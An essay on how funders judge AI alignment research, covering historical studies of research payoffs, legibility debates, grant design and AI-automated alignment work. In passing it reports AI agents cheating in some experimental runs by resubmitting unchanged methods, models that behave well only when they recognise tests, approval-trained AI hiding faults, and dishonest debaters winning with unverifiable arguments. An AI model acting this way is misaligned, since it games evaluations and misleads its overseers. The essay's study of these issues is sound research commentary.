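Ngo's candid answer weakens his own argument. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, only that people who achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. But to know that the field achieved the opposite, he has to compare what happened with what would have happened if these researchers had stayed away. One commenter offered the simpler explanation that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, a field that made no strategic mistakes might have a similar record.

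Ngo's claims about motives are even harder to check. He thinks many researchers talked themselves into projects that brought money and influence, and he says he did this himself when he joined OpenAI. He can report his own reasons, but he mostly infers other people's from what they did. He also published the series without first showing it to most of the people in it.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the same period. It holds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are called fake because they illustrate the writer's intuitions. Even if models are better aligned, that does not show which research was responsible, or whether companies would have made the same improvements anyway to please their customers.

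Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment with a research group in Prague, raised a different problem with credit. In early 2023 his group discussed ways of making language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem before answering. The group decided not to write these ideas up and worked on the theory of agents instead. Kulveit says that researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and his group had trouble raising money and keeping staff. A commenter suggested publishing a hash of such ideas, a short code that can later prove a text existed when the hash was published. Another replied that showing an idea was any good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Without such evidence, a funder can't distinguish a group that held back a dangerous idea from one that never had it.

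### Two studies of where technology came from

Ngo and Marks also disagree about how science makes progress. Marks thinks practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real, while Ngo wants researchers to follow whatever is puzzling. In the 1960s, the United States government paid for two large studies of a similar question, and they came to opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had produced better weapons. For Project Hindsight, teams of specialists compared 20 recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and several naval mines, with the older equipment each had replaced. They identified the new ideas that explained the improvements and traced each one to the people who first came up with it and tested it. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense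 Research and Engineering, 1969), counts 710 of these ideas, which it calls "events". In 61% of them, the researchers already had a specific system in mind. An earlier summary in *Science* attributed only about 0.3% of the events, or roughly two, to undirected research.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored TRACES, a 1968 study of how five innovations came about, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology attributed about 70% of the events behind these innovations to research done for the sake of knowledge, without regard for application.

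| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| How far back | To 1945, about 20 years | About 50 years, sometimes more |
| Events counted | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from research with no practical aim | About 0.3% | About 70% |

Much of the difference comes from how far back each team looked. TRACES found that basic research was most common between 20 and 30 years before an innovation, which is mostly outside Hindsight's window. Suppose an innovation rests on 100 events over 50 years. The first 30 years contain 60 events, all basic research, and the last 20 years contain 10 basic research events and 30 others. A team that looks back 50 years will find that 70% of the events were basic research, while a team that looks back 20 years will find only 25%.

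But 25% is still far more than 0.3%, so the window can't explain the whole gap. Hindsight compared new equipment with older equipment, which left out any science that both generations used. It also counted basic research as directed if the work was clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. Research by a physicist who was just curious about semiconductors could therefore count as directed if such a programme funded it. Both studies also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor improvement to one component.

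Hindsight's report acknowledges several of these limits. It says that the teams did not comprehensively examine the role of basic science, and that someone ignorant of quantum physics would have been unlikely to invent the transistor. It suggests that basic research mostly reached weapons designers through what they had learned as students and through engineering handbooks, neither of which would show up as a recent event.

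Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight. The foundation had a reason to want the result it got, but so did the Department of Defense, which concluded in its report that it should keep funding its own research because nobody else would have supplied most of the knowledge it needed.

Hindsight also tried to calculate the financial return on research, and failed. More than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system, so the cost of each had to be divided among several systems. The value of each system then had to be divided among dozens of events that were useful only in combination. A philanthropic fund is unlikely to manage this calculation for a theorem about agents, since the Pentagon could not do it for missiles that already existed.

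Hindsight also found that several important scientific contributions came from people whose peers disagreed with their approach, a result that is less famous but more useful to funders. In the cases the team examined, the successful researcher had left the group and found money elsewhere. The report recommends keeping several sources of funding for every field, which is a good reason to worry when one philanthropy funds most of the work on a subject.

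### After three years and after fifteen

According to Hindsight, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a system in development, while some undirected research took 20 or more. A funder who checks an alignment agenda after three years should therefore expect that nobody has used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agenda has a 20% chance of being valuable. A valuable agenda has a 5% chance of being put to practical use within three years and a 60% chance within fifteen, and a worthless one never is. The chance that the agenda is valuable then falls only to 19% after three years without use, and to 9% after fifteen.

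After three years, a reviewer learns more by asking whether the researchers have answered any of their own questions, whether anyone outside the group has built on the answers, and which approaches they have abandoned. Even good answers do not show that the work will make AI safer. MIRI had an impressive theorem within a year of its lukewarm reviews, but its leaders later lost hope that such research would succeed in time.

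After fifteen years, practical uses are much easier to see, but credit is harder to assign. An evaluator who started from the Gemini probes and looked back three years would mostly find engineering at Google. If they looked back ten years, they would also find Alain and Bengio, and if they looked back a century, the statisticians who invented linear classifiers. Fifteen years may also be too long to wait if the AI systems the research was meant for arrive sooner.

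Hindsight and TRACES started from successes and worked backward, so neither can show how much basic research led nowhere. A funder should start from all its grants and follow them forward, as Sempere did, and should write down at the outset what it expects from each. One commenter on his experiment suggested asking people, before a grant is made, to predict the value they will later assign to it. This would show whose forecasts are accurate, although a forecaster who liked a project might grade it generously.

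Funders could learn more about counterfactuals by following the applicants they turned down. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, all of which its staff had liked enough to help improve. If UK AISI checked in a few years how many of the 41 went ahead anyway, it could roughly estimate how much of the funded work would have happened without its money. The comparison would be less useful for judging the value of that work, because one very successful project in either group could outweigh all the others.

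## What the demand for legible research does to the choice of research

Legible research is easier to fund, publish and defend. Researchers know this, so it may affect what they work on long before anyone judges a proposal. Even a funder that tracked every proposal it rejected would miss the projects that researchers never proposed because they didn't expect anyone to fund them.

Critics say the demand for legible research leads researchers to move to questions with measurable answers, improve the measurements instead of what the measurements stand for, and write theories of change to please funders. They say it also leads funders to prefer people with conventional credentials. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

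### Four effects on researchers

A junior alignment researcher, commenting under a 2024 essay, thought that almost all beginners have an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than they should. The researcher said they would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress. They still thought one good paper was worth having, because it shows that its author can do research. This is only one person's account, but it is a clear example of grant terms affecting what someone works on.

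According to *What just happened?*, alignment research as a whole began to turn practical and empirical around the time OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. The new money may have caused this, but neural networks were also improving quickly, which gave researchers real systems to experiment on. The size of the shift is hard to measure because surveys like Arb Research's mostly miss theory that nobody has written up.

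Müller (2026), who has applied for grants and judged them for almost four decades, describes a similar shift in European science in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*. Applicants learn to stress feasibility, present preliminary results and specify outcomes, which moves the whole system towards "research that can be credibly promised". Müller has seen brilliant researchers lose funding because they admitted uncertainty, and mediocre projects win it because their work plans were detailed. These are personal observations, without data on how common such cases are.

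There is better evidence that researchers optimise proxies. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on reconstruction error for months because it believed it was a good measure of progress, so a proxy can mislead researchers who aren't trying to impress a funder.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models and finds that their scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and with the computing power used to train them. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher score as progress on safety without having done any safety research. The paper does not show how often companies make this mistake. It proposes that a goal should count as a safety goal only if researchers can separate it empirically from general improvements in AI. Learning theory would probably fail that test, because it also helps engineers train better models.

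Benchmarks can also measure the wrong part of a model's behaviour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI research mostly tries to improve averages, while alignment has to deal with the worst case. A model that behaves well in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 has an excellent average but could do serious harm in the remaining one. The paper also says that mainstream research only weakly rewards negative results, so people who find that a popular proxy is useless have little reason to write it up.

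The best evidence of theories of change written to please funders comes from outside AI. Public funders in Britain and Australia used to ask applicants to explain in advance what social or economic impact their research would have. *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) reported that when the impact was not obvious, this could lead academics to "embellish and create stories". The research involved interviews with 50 academics in the two countries (University of York, 2016), which is enough to show that embellishment happens, but not how often. By January 2020, Britain's main public research funder was planning to drop these explanations from its applications (Watermeyer, 2020, *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?*).

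Research with an indirect payoff is especially prone to this problem, because its impact is almost never obvious. But nobody seems to have done a comparable study of alignment researchers. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier survey of the field, predicted that people would misuse the word "alignment" because it brings money and goodwill. One commenter on the 2024 essay claimed that researchers used to say openly that the real problems were too hard, so they would seek money for something vaguely related. Another commenter disagreed, reporting that almost all the alignment researchers they knew said they were working on the main problem, and that about 90% seemed to be doing work that would help with it.

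There is no known documented case of an alignment funder choosing a weaker applicant because of their credentials, but Müller explains how it could happen. In a specialised field, the best-qualified reviewers often have ties to the applicants, so conflict-of-interest rules push panels towards reviewers who know less about the subject and have to rely on signals such as prestige. Alignment theory has few experts, so it should be vulnerable to this.

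But *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) found little sign of such bias in biomedical research. It analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to published papers, and the measures of gender and global affiliation it examined explained less than 1% of the variation. The experts had whole papers to judge, though, and a grantmaker with a 300-word outline may pay more attention to the applicant's CV. A strong record is also evidence of ability, so preferring applicants who have one is not necessarily a mistake.

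### Fair judges and uncertain scores

Judges with no bias at all can still disfavour research with an indirect payoff if its value is harder to estimate. Suppose that a funder's score for each proposal equals the project's true value plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve. The average project of either kind has a value of 0, which means that it is just worth its cost. The more widely the true values vary compared with the errors, the more the funder should trust the scores:

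reliability = variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

A project's expected value is then its score multiplied by the reliability. With these invented numbers, two projects get the same score but should get very different estimates.

| | Direct project | Indirect project |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true value | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of scoring error | 0.5 | 4 |
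| Reliability | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2 |
| Score | +2 | +2 |
| Expected value | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the true value is above 3 | about 0.1% | about 7% |

A funder who chooses by expected value will pick the direct project, although the indirect one is far more likely to be a great success. The indirect project would need a score of 8 to match the direct one, but the form's scale stops at 5.

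About 21% of indirect projects and 5% of direct ones are truly worth more than 1.6, but the funder can't see true values. Based on these scores, only about 4% of either kind have an expected value that high. The uncertainty erases the indirect projects' whole advantage, even though nobody has treated them unfairly.

Expected value is still the right criterion for a funder who backs many projects and cares equally about every unit of benefit. It includes both the 7% chance of a great success and the 41% chance that the indirect project is worth less than its cost. It is the wrong criterion if only breakthroughs matter, for instance because small improvements can't make advanced AI safe. It is also wrong for a funder who can start with a small grant and stop if the work goes badly, since that funder can avoid much of the loss and keep the chance of a large gain.

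The bell curve may also be the wrong distribution. Most of the researchers in Sempere's experiment thought one grant accounted for most of the combined value of all nine. If indirect research occasionally produces enormous successes, its expected value could be much higher than 0.4.

The most important assumption is that scores for indirect research contain more error. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as often on novel papers as on other papers. The study is a reason not to assume that unusual work always gets less reliable scores, though novel research isn't the same as research with an indirect payoff.

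Scores for ordinary research may also be much less reliable than the example supposes. In the simplest analysis by Ward and colleagues, differences between papers explained only 18% of the variation in ratings, while differences in how strict the judges were explained 26%. In the most detailed analysis, the judges explained 61% and the papers and journals together 7%, largely because judges gave different weight to the same qualities. The judges were rating papers they had chosen to recommend, so the range of quality was narrow. But if the direct project's score also had a reliability of 0.2, its expected value would fall to 0.4 and the two projects would tie. The direct project has a clearer advantage when it applies for renewal, because by then the funder can see its results.

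Better statistics would not necessarily help theorists. Many funders rank proposals by their average score, while *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes a Bayesian ranking that accounts for how uncertain the scores are. A funder who used such a method and found scores for theory especially unreliable would mark down a highly rated theory project even further. Averaging scores from 16 reviewers who made independent mistakes would cut the error from 4 to 1 and raise the indirect project's expected value to 1.6, but few theoretical agendas have that many reviewers.

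### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks most of the field has already moved to problems that are easy to make progress on, instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. His December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* opens by comparing alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke, who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

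He imagines two beginners with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if, for example, someone or something has tampered with the cameras people use to check on it. After a few months, she correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, but they find it very hard to see whether it matters.

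The effect compounds quickly. Suppose 100 people start on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, and at the end of each grant 80% of those remaining in the first group and 30% in the second continue. After three grants, about 51 people are still working on easy problems and about three on hard ones.

Wentworth also thinks that a researcher who glimpses the hardest part of a problem but sees no way to start may turn to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. He adds that the head of an AI company who wants to move fast will tend to adopt the views of whichever safety expert objects least. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says often see ways into the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

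Wentworth admits that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but the essay assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things. Many of the objections in the comments were to this assumption. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later defended ambitious interpretability, compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. Many language experts had wrongly dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress towards real understanding. Gao thought that at least 90% of the papers at a conference like NeurIPS were useless for building general AI, yet AI advanced alarmingly fast.

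Wentworth replied that most alignment work was bad, including the most popular work. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI capabilities, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how models improve with scale. This is good evidence that a field can succeed despite poor taste. But researchers who ignored larger models could change their minds once they saw how well those models worked, and alignment researchers have no such test for problems that only future systems will have. The disagreement was also limited because Wentworth exempted interpretability, which he thought could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long.

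Another commenter pointed out that theorists do not agree about which problems are the hard ones. The lists that Wentworth linked to all differed, and Paul Christiano wrote down 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Someone who spends ten years on the wrong hard problem may achieve no more than Bob. The commenter guessed that this kind of persistence had damaged the field as much as searching under the streetlight had.

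Another reader thought Wentworth was overconfident about both of his examples. Worst-case theoretical objections to a method don't prove that a messier version will fail in practice, so Alice may have given up too early. If so, the selection effect is even more worrying, because the field is losing people from problems they might have solved.

Wentworth's account of who enters the field also fits poorly with data from MATS, a large programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. He blamed recruitment through university clubs, which he said mostly attract ordinary undergraduates in science and engineering, but only about 20% of recent MATS participants were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In LessWrong's annual review, one reader gave his essay −4 and dismissed most of it as a complaint about other people's taste. Another gave it +4 and found the idea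 of flinching insightful, but thought curiosity could lead to great work without any direct attempt to solve "the problem".

Most of these objections don't refute the selection argument, which assumes only that hard problems produce fewer visible results per grant and that researchers and funders respond to visible results. It does not depend on Wentworth's opinion of his colleagues. Both assumptions are very plausible, although nobody has measured the size of the effect. This doesn't mean that funders should favour researchers without visible results, since many of them are also working on problems that don't matter, and making no progress. One commenter doubted that any large funder could tell which researchers were seriously trying to solve the hard problems.

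### Problems that leaders can understand

Wei Dai's November 2025 argument is about legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, not legible research. Research can be legible even when the problem it addresses is not. For example, almost anyone could check an experiment on whether rewording moral questions changes a model's answers, but few executives would see why it matters whether AI is good at philosophy, one of the problems Dai considers illegible.

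In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves researchers less time for the problems that leaders do not understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely. On this argument, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders are then likely to wait.

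Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers will solve a legible problem in five years and an illegible one in eight. A company that waits only for the legible problem will release its AI three years too early. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in three years, the company will release the AI five years too early. If they instead explain the illegible problem well enough for the company's leaders to understand it, the company will wait eight years.

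One objection to Dai's argument is that leaders may not wait for any problem to be solved before they release an AI. One commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If a company will release its AI after two years regardless, solving the legible problem sooner makes people safer. Dai answered that his argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay a release. The argument then still holds, but a funder would have to know which problems those are to apply it. Some dangers do lead companies to hold a model back, as when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general use.

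Even if leaders wait for some problems to be solved, much useful safety work may have no effect on timing. Dai had the idea after feeling inexplicably bad about the news that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that without Carlsmith's help, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave would be worse, but dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

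Working on legible problems can also help researchers solve less legible ones later. Dai attributes this argument to Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. In Dai's account, researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones, so RLHF was worth working on even if the harder problem is less legible. Dai doubts that the later problem depends so much on the earlier one. He would also ask Christiano whether problems that are less legible still would be safer and more valuable to work on.

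RLHF is a difficult example for both sides, because its developers learned a lot about training language models but OpenAI also used it to build ChatGPT. Wentworth, commenting on Dai's essay, was suspicious of arguments that a real improvement is bad because of how other people will react. But he thought that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones directly worse, and RLHF was his main example. He did not explain why in that comment, but one plausible reason is that RLHF rewards answers people approve of, which could teach a model to hide its faults.

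Some illegible problems may get little attention because they are not very important. One commenter suspected that this was true of many of them and feared that Dai's advice would lead scarce researchers into fruitless work. Dai had left examples out of the essay because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but he later published a list of problems he had tried to make legible. The list did not persuade the commenter, who thought that many of the philosophical problems could wait until people had built an AI that lets them correct it. The commenter also thought that a problem should lose credibility the longer people try and fail to explain how it could cause a catastrophe.

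This is a sensible test, although it would undervalue problems that almost nobody has tried to explain. Dai also cited a philosopher who thought some of these problems were important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. That is evidence of neglect, but a funder can't conclude from it that the neglect is a mistake.

Problems may also become easier to solve as they become legible. Once researchers can demonstrate a danger in a real model, they can test solutions. The best time to work on some problems may therefore be just after leaders begin to understand them, which is when Dai's argument implies that researchers should consider moving on.

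Dai's argument gives funders no reason to avoid legible research, which is often the best way to make a problem legible. For example, executives could easily dismiss the idea that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, but this became harder after Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The case for legibility

People who spend other people's money owe them an explanation. UK AISI distributes public funds, and a minister can't easily defend a grant by saying that experts found it exciting. Even Müller, who wants funders to tolerate more uncertainty, accepts that it is hard to justify spending public money on research that may fail or change direction. Private foundations have more freedom, but their donors still need some way to tell if the money is achieving nothing.

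Legible research also gives some protection against favouritism. If only insiders can tell whether work is good, a rejected applicant can't show that a decision was unfair, and the insiders may not notice that they are favouring their friends. An outsider can at least cite a benchmark result or a proof as evidence.

Funders can make their own decisions more legible too. Ward and colleagues recommend regular "noise audits", which measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the judges and how much from the work. A fund where one manager investigates each application could have several managers score a sample of proposals separately. If the scores depended mostly on who read the proposal, theorists and other applicants would have equal reason to complain.

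Clear tests also help researchers abandon bad ideas. Google DeepMind had such a test for sparse autoencoders, but nobody could run a comparable one on MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty. MIRI's leaders eventually lost hope in agent foundations without any result that settled whether the theory would have worked.

Outsiders may need legible research most. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a physics PhD student, the kind of person he wants to recruit, asked how to start. The student had no project ideas yet, and the only obvious route was to apply to MATS, which seemed likely to lead to streetlight research. Some commenters thought the mentors and the arguments with other participants would be valuable anyway. Another wanted the student to avoid the programme and suggested that about $30,000 a year would be enough to start thinking about alignment independently. But a funder asked for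 that money could judge only the student's record in physics.

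## Funding research without forecasting its payoff

A funder can't predict what a physics student will discover in a year of thinking about alignment, but can still decide that the year is worth $30,000. The funder might choose the student for their ability, or might plan to pay for fifty such students and expect most of them to find nothing. Both approaches require judgement, but funders can apply it to something they know more about than the eventual value of a theory.

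### Accepting many failures

Open Philanthropy called its approach *hits-based giving*. It expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, and was open to projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. On this view, a $1 million grant that is certain to save 500 lives is exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of saving 5,000. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in 2016, and Coefficient Giving still considers it central to its grantmaking.

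The approach gives up several ordinary safeguards. Open Philanthropy did not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a justification that would convince outsiders. It worried that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to explain in public, so other people wrote the public explanation after the decision. It also wanted few people to make each decision, because large groups tend to compromise on choices that are easy to defend but rarely extraordinary. These practices reduce the pressure to do research whose value is easy to show, but they make bad grants harder to spot.

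The funder must still judge how much good a project would do if everything went right, and how much harm it would do if it went wrong. Funders learn slowly from experience. If each project has a 10% chance of success, ten in a row will fail 35% of the time, so a funder with ten failures may have been unlucky or may have poor judgement.

Shared assumptions are a bigger danger. Twenty independent projects with a 10% chance each have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose that none of the twenty can succeed unless superintelligence is at least ten years away, and that the chance of this is 50%. If each project has a 20% chance given enough time, its overall chance is still 10%. But the chance of at least one success falls to 49%, and adding a hundred similar projects would hardly raise it.

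Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving co-founded, runs a portfolio of this kind inside one organisation. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that its first research areas are learning theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. He hopes a few of them succeed, and a convincing demonstration that some approach cannot work would count as a success.

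Resolution also expects its areas to fill each other's gaps. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for, and oversight research might fill that gap. If so, a funder who scored each area separately would undervalue the whole. But the areas also share leaders, rely on automation and need enough time, and Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. Diversification also won't help if aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, as Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in an August 2026 debate with Irving, who strongly disagreed (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026).

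### Long support for people

The best evidence for funding people instead of projects comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute chooses people, appoints them for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants usually run for three to five years, pay for a project described in advance, and are hard to renew after disappointing results.

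The study followed 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s and about 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the investigators before the appointments, and compared how the two groups' output changed. They estimated that the appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjustment for the papers' age. One would expect more hits and more flops from people who take bigger risks.

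The scientists weren't assigned at random, however, so the institute may have been good at picking people who were about to do their best work. Matching them on past achievements can't rule this out. The institute also gave them generous funding and prestige, so freedom may explain only part of the difference. Everyone in the study was already outstanding, so it's unclear whether beginners would use the same freedom equally well. And the results are measured in citations, which are weak evidence of whether alignment research reduces risk.

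Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is partly a bet on people, and Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial autonomy over what they study and whom they hire. It does not plan to take on people who still need much mentoring, so the physics student would have to look elsewhere. It also admits that it may make experienced founders even scarcer for other organisations. There may not be time for long appointments either. If Irving is right, superintelligence will arrive before a five-year appointment ends.

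### Delegation and lotteries

A donor who cannot judge researchers may still be able to judge grantmakers. OpenAI chose the Alignment Project to receive $7.5 million partly because UK AISI already had a working process and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. OpenAI wanted "uncorrelated work", and the fund's subjects range from cryptography to cognitive science. A company whose own researchers mostly run experiments on large models would probably have chosen a narrower range of subjects itself.

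Giving money to several grantmakers helps most when they think differently. Suppose any one grantmaker has a 20% chance of recognising a strange but valuable proposal. If four grantmakers judge it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 59%, but if all four rely on the same adviser, the chance stays at 20%. Independence also makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If each grantmaker has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding such a project, the chance that at least one does is 34%.

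Independent evaluators are hard to find in alignment theory. Irving helped run the Alignment Project, now leads research at an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, and sits on the Alignment Journal's advisory board. Jacob Tsimerman, whose institute Coefficient Giving also funds, is on the same board and works on AI safety at OpenAI. Resolution will use a small part of its grant to fund other people's alignment research. These people may well choose good projects, but someone who applied to four funds that all consulted them would not get four independent judgments.

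When a funder chooses proposals by lottery, the final choice doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals near its cutoff that reviewers cannot separate, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for unusual projects that pass a basic check. There is no well-known case of a major alignment funder doing the same. Reviewers still have to decide which proposals enter the draw, and most proposals are rejected at that screening stage. UK AISI cut more than 800 applications to 101 before its final panel saw any.

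If UK AISI had then drawn 60 of the 101 at random, it would have lost the benefit of the panel's knowledge, but that loss might have been small. If ten of the 101 were valuable and the panel picked seven of them, a lottery would have picked about six. A lottery would also have saved the experts' time and removed any bias they had against novelty. A later comparison of the 60 funded teams with the 41 rejected ones would have been a proper experiment, because only chance would have determined which teams were funded.

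### Prizes and commissioned projects

A prize lets a funder wait for an answer before paying, although someone must first decide that the problem is worth a contest. In early 2022 Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Wentworth's imaginary Alice got stuck on. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, with 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but nobody solved the problem. The judges mainly asked whether they could think of a situation in which a proposal would fail, which is far easier than forecasting whether it will make AI safer.

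Funders can also wait to reward research until people can see what it was worth. They then don't have to forecast its value, but judging it in hindsight is also hard, and researchers need income in the meantime. Suppose a theory would cost $200,000 to develop and has a 10% chance of proving valuable. An investor who covered the cost would need a reward of $2 million to break even on average. If the reward came ten years later and the investor wanted 7% a year, it would have to be about $3.9 million. The investor would also have to trust that a funder will still exist, still care and agree that the theory was valuable. People have tried selling claims on future rewards in small markets, but no large alignment funder has made a well-known commitment to buy them.

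In *active grantmaking*, the funder decides what the field lacks, defines a project and finds people to do it. Ordinary applicants have to spot a gap, design a project and run it well, and few people are good at all three. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separates these jobs in a programme for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI. It accepts proposals from people who do not intend to run them, pays $10,000 for each one it publishes, and then helps to find funding and a leader. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full time to look for problems that nobody has taken responsibility for.

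Neither programme is specifically for alignment theory, but the method would suit the two mathematicians who could prove theorems about generalisation without knowing which ones matter for safety. It would not have produced logical induction, which no funder could have commissioned because MIRI came across the question while working on a puzzle. Active grantmaking also takes more judgement than the other methods, because the funder has to know which questions matter before anyone applies. Grantmakers who are already short of time may do this badly.

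### Trying an agenda with AI labour

Funders would need to guess less if they could try an agenda for a few thousand dollars. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents then shared what they had learned and tried again.

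For all ten faults, the top method improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. A full 48-hour run by five agents cost about $960, plus computing power for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work.

The best AI methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults those researchers had tackled. The comparison was unequal, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Those attempts matter to funders because nobody had to decide beforehand which of them deserved support. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results, so an expert's choice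 of direction added little on these problems.

Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, but even with these faults the agents needed close supervision. Improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not generalise. The team also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance.

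Although theory has no benchmarks, Irving argues that it may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof, which gives the AI a clear signal of whether it has succeeded. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how one researcher at Resolution used agents to translate resolution of singularities, a known theorem that singular learning theory depends on, into the proof language Lean. The researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan, and more agents then carried it out in about a week, producing some 600,000 lines.

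The AI use cost an estimated $135,000 (about £100,000), near the bottom of the range for an Alignment Project grant, which usually pays for many months of work. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. The agents could follow existing textbooks and papers, though, so the project shows that theorists can build their tools quickly but doesn't show that agents can work out a new agenda.

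An AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) points out that AI has become superhuman at research before it can act broadly on its own in the world, and calls this order lucky for safety. If that order holds for a while, funders could use AI on research agendas that would otherwise have taken decades. But mathematicians had agreed since the nineteenth century that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, and there is no such agreement about any open question in agent foundations.

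### Choosing questions and judging answers

Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse than the best human researchers at choosing which theorems to prove. It plans to rely on experienced people for those choices. It also plans to use experiments as a second check, because its proofs will be about simplified versions of real AI systems.

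Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, separate crisp tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about what counts as success. Deciding which research directions deserve resources is fuzzy, and so is deciding what a result about today's models implies for much more capable ones. They expect that as automation advances, human researchers will come to resemble a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. Automation would then leave the funder's problem unsolved, and many more people would face it. Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper and so is well aware of the difficulty.

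AI may make relevance harder to judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train AI to win human approval, its remaining mistakes will be the ones people are least likely to notice. Copies of the same model also tend to share blind spots, so agreement among ten teams of copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent groups of people.

Irving recalls an OpenAI experiment in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find its flaw. An AI-written case for a theorem's importance could fool a funder in the same way, even if every proof in it were correct.

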